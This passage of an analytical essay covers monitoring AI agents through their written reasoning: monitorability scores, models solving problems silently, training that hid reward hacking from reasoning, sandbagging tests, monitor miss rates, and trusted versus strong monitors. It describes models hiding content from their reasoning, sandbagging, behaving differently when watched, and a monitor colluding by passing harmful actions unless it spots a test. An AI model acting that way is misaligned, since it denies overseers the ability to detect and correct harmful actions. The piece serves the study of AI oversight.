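| C | 85.6% | 0.1% | 0.855 | 46% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.1% |

An operator would much prefer monitor C, although A and B have the same score. The score is useful for comparing how readable different models are, but it doesn't show whether a monitor is good enough to use.

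### More time for a weak monitor

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that could read an agent's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Most of the frontier models tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

The experiments also paired a weak monitor with a strong agent. Letting the monitor think for longer improved its results, and helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. The reason may be that longer thinking helps a monitor use the evidence it has but can't supply missing evidence. A monitor that sees only one harmless-looking command may run out of things to work out within seconds, while one that also has ten pages of planning can keep comparing the plan with what the agent did.

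This helps developers who want to use a trusted monitor, because they can give it more thinking time without switching to a stronger model. But thinking time can also make a model better at deceiving people. If operators trust a model because it failed to deceive people in tests, those tests need to have given it at least as much thinking time as it will get as a monitor.

The capability gap seems to matter more when the monitor cannot see the agent's reasoning. In separate tests of many agent-monitor pairs where the reasoning was hidden, agents were more likely to escape notice the more capable they were relative to the monitor.

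A developer can also make the agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can often do at least as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and it leaves more text for a monitor to read. It usually takes more computation in total, and the OpenAI researchers call this extra computation the monitorability tax.

For example, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task in 1,000 tokens, and a model with 25 billion needs 6,000. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model uses 25 × 6,000 = 150,000 units and the large one uses 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The tax is 50%, and in return the small model produces six times as much reasoning, which the monitor needs more computation to read.

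Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer is possible only when the smaller model can do the job. On the hardest tasks, the large model may already need to reason at length, and no amount of extra reasoning would let the smaller one match it. Monitors are also likely to have the most trouble judging the results of these tasks.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Researchers already knew that this source of evidence might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it promising but imperfect, and asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect it. Much of the hope rested on models needing to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, as people need paper for long division.

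In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told to. This is somewhat reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily keep incriminating material out of it.

By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and control what their reasoning contains. Models got better at the first as their perplexity fell, and some architectural changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over their reasoning.

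Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the correct next token)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Initial training mainly aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't avoid the side effect without giving up much of what makes new models better. One plausible reason for the link is that people skip steps when they write, so a model has to do those steps internally to predict the next line.

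draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same correlation and asked all frontier developers to publish their figures. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, so a correlation between models can't isolate the effect of perplexity. But some effect of this kind would be surprising only if better prediction required no extra thought.

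The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that UK AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems are neater than most of an agent's work, but errors in the estimates are far too small to explain an almost sevenfold increase.

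In the same tests, UK AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested only models that were explicitly instructed to do this, and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

Newer models don't always have more control over their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for such control did not exist yet.

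OpenAI acknowledges that both abilities are indirect measures. A model may write out its working even when it could solve the problem silently, and it may have no reason to leave something out even if it can. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitorability test used.

However, direct measurements have also started to fall. *astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The essay predicts that reading a model's reasoning will very probably no longer serve its present purpose within a year. This is one critic's forecast, and OpenAI is putting more money into other methods, but a decline is consistent with UK AISI's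 results. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, they reported that many of the properties they tracked were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Monitors that see only an agent's actions are not a full replacement. In UK AISI's simulated tests, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier models did, though it still caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complex actions.

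### Missing evidence and unread evidence

When a monitor's results get worse, a developer needs to know whether the evidence is gone or the monitor failed to interpret it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI also draw this distinction for written reasoning.

A monitor doesn't need a complete record of the model's thinking, only enough to work out the property it is looking for. In their example, a model doing long multiplication skips writing "2 × 2 = 4", and any monitor that can do basic multiplication can fill the gap. A more knowledgeable monitor can fill larger gaps, so the same text may be enough for a strong monitor but not for a weak one.

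Training that puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning text can remove evidence of misbehavior from it. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that applied this pressure and was not part of any production model. Researchers measured reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

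Even a monitor that understood the reasoning perfectly, but read nothing else, could therefore have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. Meanwhile, features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number not revealed in the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1).

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that training pressure on the written reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run. Developers can avoid this kind of adaptation, and OpenAI says it aims not to apply strong pressure to the reasoning. Unwritten reasoning that comes from better initial training is much harder to avoid.

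A single monitor's score doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or the monitor failed to use it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the watched model, independent of the monitor, but any score still depends on the monitor that produced it. The paper used Qwen2.5-32B as its main monitor and repeated some of the analysis with another. A developer could go further and give the same transcripts to a series of stronger monitors. If the results kept improving, the original monitor lacked skill. If all the monitors performed about equally well, the evidence was probably missing, although an even stronger monitor might still find some.

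If the evidence is missing, the developer has to change the agent or find another source, such as the activations that probes read.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose changing the agent. After ordinary training, they add a stage that rewards the model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure how informative the reasoning is by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output.

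Suppose that, from the prompt alone, a model is equally likely to cheat or not, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning always lets a reader predict which it will do with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information. The extra training increases this information. It doesn't use a monitor or any labels, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular checker.

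Bakker and Anwar tried the training method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had been trained further on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In undegraded models, the method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers.

This is the best evidence so far that the decline can be reversed. But all three models had lost monitorability in known ways, and none was a frontier model that had simply become good at thinking silently. The reward also covers everything about the output, so a developer would have to check that the extra information was about what matters.

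### Whether the tests can be trusted

A monitorability score can fall because of the test itself. OpenAI's researchers saw this in a sandbagging test, where a model has a reason to do worse than it could. The score seemed to fall over the course of a large training run, as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging.

The model had mostly stopped sandbagging. An intervention test runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, a model might by chance give the target answer 7 times with it and 5 times without. The original scoring kept every problem where the target answer was more common with the change, which includes roughly half of the problems where the change has no effect. The monitor then lost marks on those problems for not detecting an influence that did not exist.

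Guan and colleagues fixed this by using 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether a problem counts and the other 12 to calculate the score. A problem counts only if the difference between the two rates is more than 1.96 times its standard error, so 12 runs against 4 would qualify and 5 against 3 would not. The score needs separate runs because when a problem is chosen for its large difference, part of that difference is, on average, due to luck. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified from about step 600 of training onward, so the researchers no longer report a score for that period.

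The correction removes one false alarm about declining monitorability, but it doesn't explain UK AISI's results, which come from different tests, or the silent hacks in Google's training run.

Other errors make monitors look too good. To estimate how much cheating one of its monitors missed, UK AISI tested it on examples that people had found by hand. Cheating that people can find is probably also easier for a monitor to find. If people and the monitor both overlook some kind of cheating, it won't appear in the estimate.

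A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the test cases. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a UK AISI study in which one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the researchers prepared the cases.

A miss rate is therefore meaningful only with a description of the cases. UK AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, so even cases collected from real use may not represent what an agent would do unobserved.

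### Weak and trusted, or strong and tested

Developers who use a frontier model as a monitor can't rely on the main argument for trusting a weak model. People disagree about whether this is a mistake.

Those who favour strong monitors argue first that it is hard to establish that any general model is trustworthy. At some level of ability, a developer can no longer assume that a model is too weak to deceive anyone. Developers are unlikely to say clearly which model first crossed that line, because they release models often and in small steps, the tests give unclear results, and employees can honestly disagree about them. A company also has little to gain from declaring that it can't trust its newest product. As a result, staff will probably have no agreed list of trusted models to choose from.

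Testing whether a model works as a monitor is much easier than testing whether it is trustworthy in general. Developers can plant harmful actions in otherwise ordinary transcripts and count how many the model flags. A model that passes can be trusted for that task, but not necessarily for others. Using a strong monitor may not cost more, because new models are often cheaper to run than older, weaker ones.

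However, a monitor that resembles the agent may share its faults. If training has taught both to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, the monitor will approve it without intending to deceive. Planted cases can reveal this only if someone has thought to plant that shortcut. Using another company's model as the monitor should help, but companies train on much of the same text with similar methods, so some shared faults will probably remain.

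The monitor may also deliberately pass the agent's harmful actions. Suppose it catches all of 300 planted cases. If its misses are random, this is strong evidence that it rarely misses such cases, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result. But a monitor that deliberately passes harmful actions except when it recognises a test could also catch all 300.

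How well the test works against such a monitor depends on how often the monitor mistakes a planted case for a real one. If it does so 1% of the time, 300 cases have a 95% chance of exposing it, but at 0.1% the chance falls to 26%. Running more cases and making them more realistic help equally, but models are getting better at recognising tests.

Real harmful actions are rare, which helps developers test a monitor. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the developer plants harmful actions at ten times that rate during normal use. Ten out of every eleven harmful actions the monitor sees are then tests. If it can't tell the tests from the real actions, the developer will catch it about ten times for each real action it lets through. But testing a strong monitor is ongoing work, because someone has to keep making convincing cases for as long as the monitor is in use.

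A weak monitor depends more than a strong one on the agent's written reasoning. A modest model can recognise a plan to disable a safeguard if the agent writes it down, but if the agent only acts, the monitor has to infer the purpose, and the capability gap matters more. As models do more of their thinking silently, trusted monitors that were strong enough to read such plans may be too weak to reconstruct them, so they could fall behind even if the agents never tried to hide anything.

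A developer can run a trusted monitor alongside a stronger, untrusted one. Suppose the trusted monitor catches 40% of harmful actions and the strong one catches 90%. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 94%, which is hardly worth the extra false alarms. The trusted monitor is useful when the strong one colludes with the agent and catches none of its harmful actions. The trusted monitor would still catch 40% of them. If a plan needed five harmful actions and the chances of catching each were independent, it would catch at least one 92% of the time, but it would miss a plan that needed only one 60% of the time.
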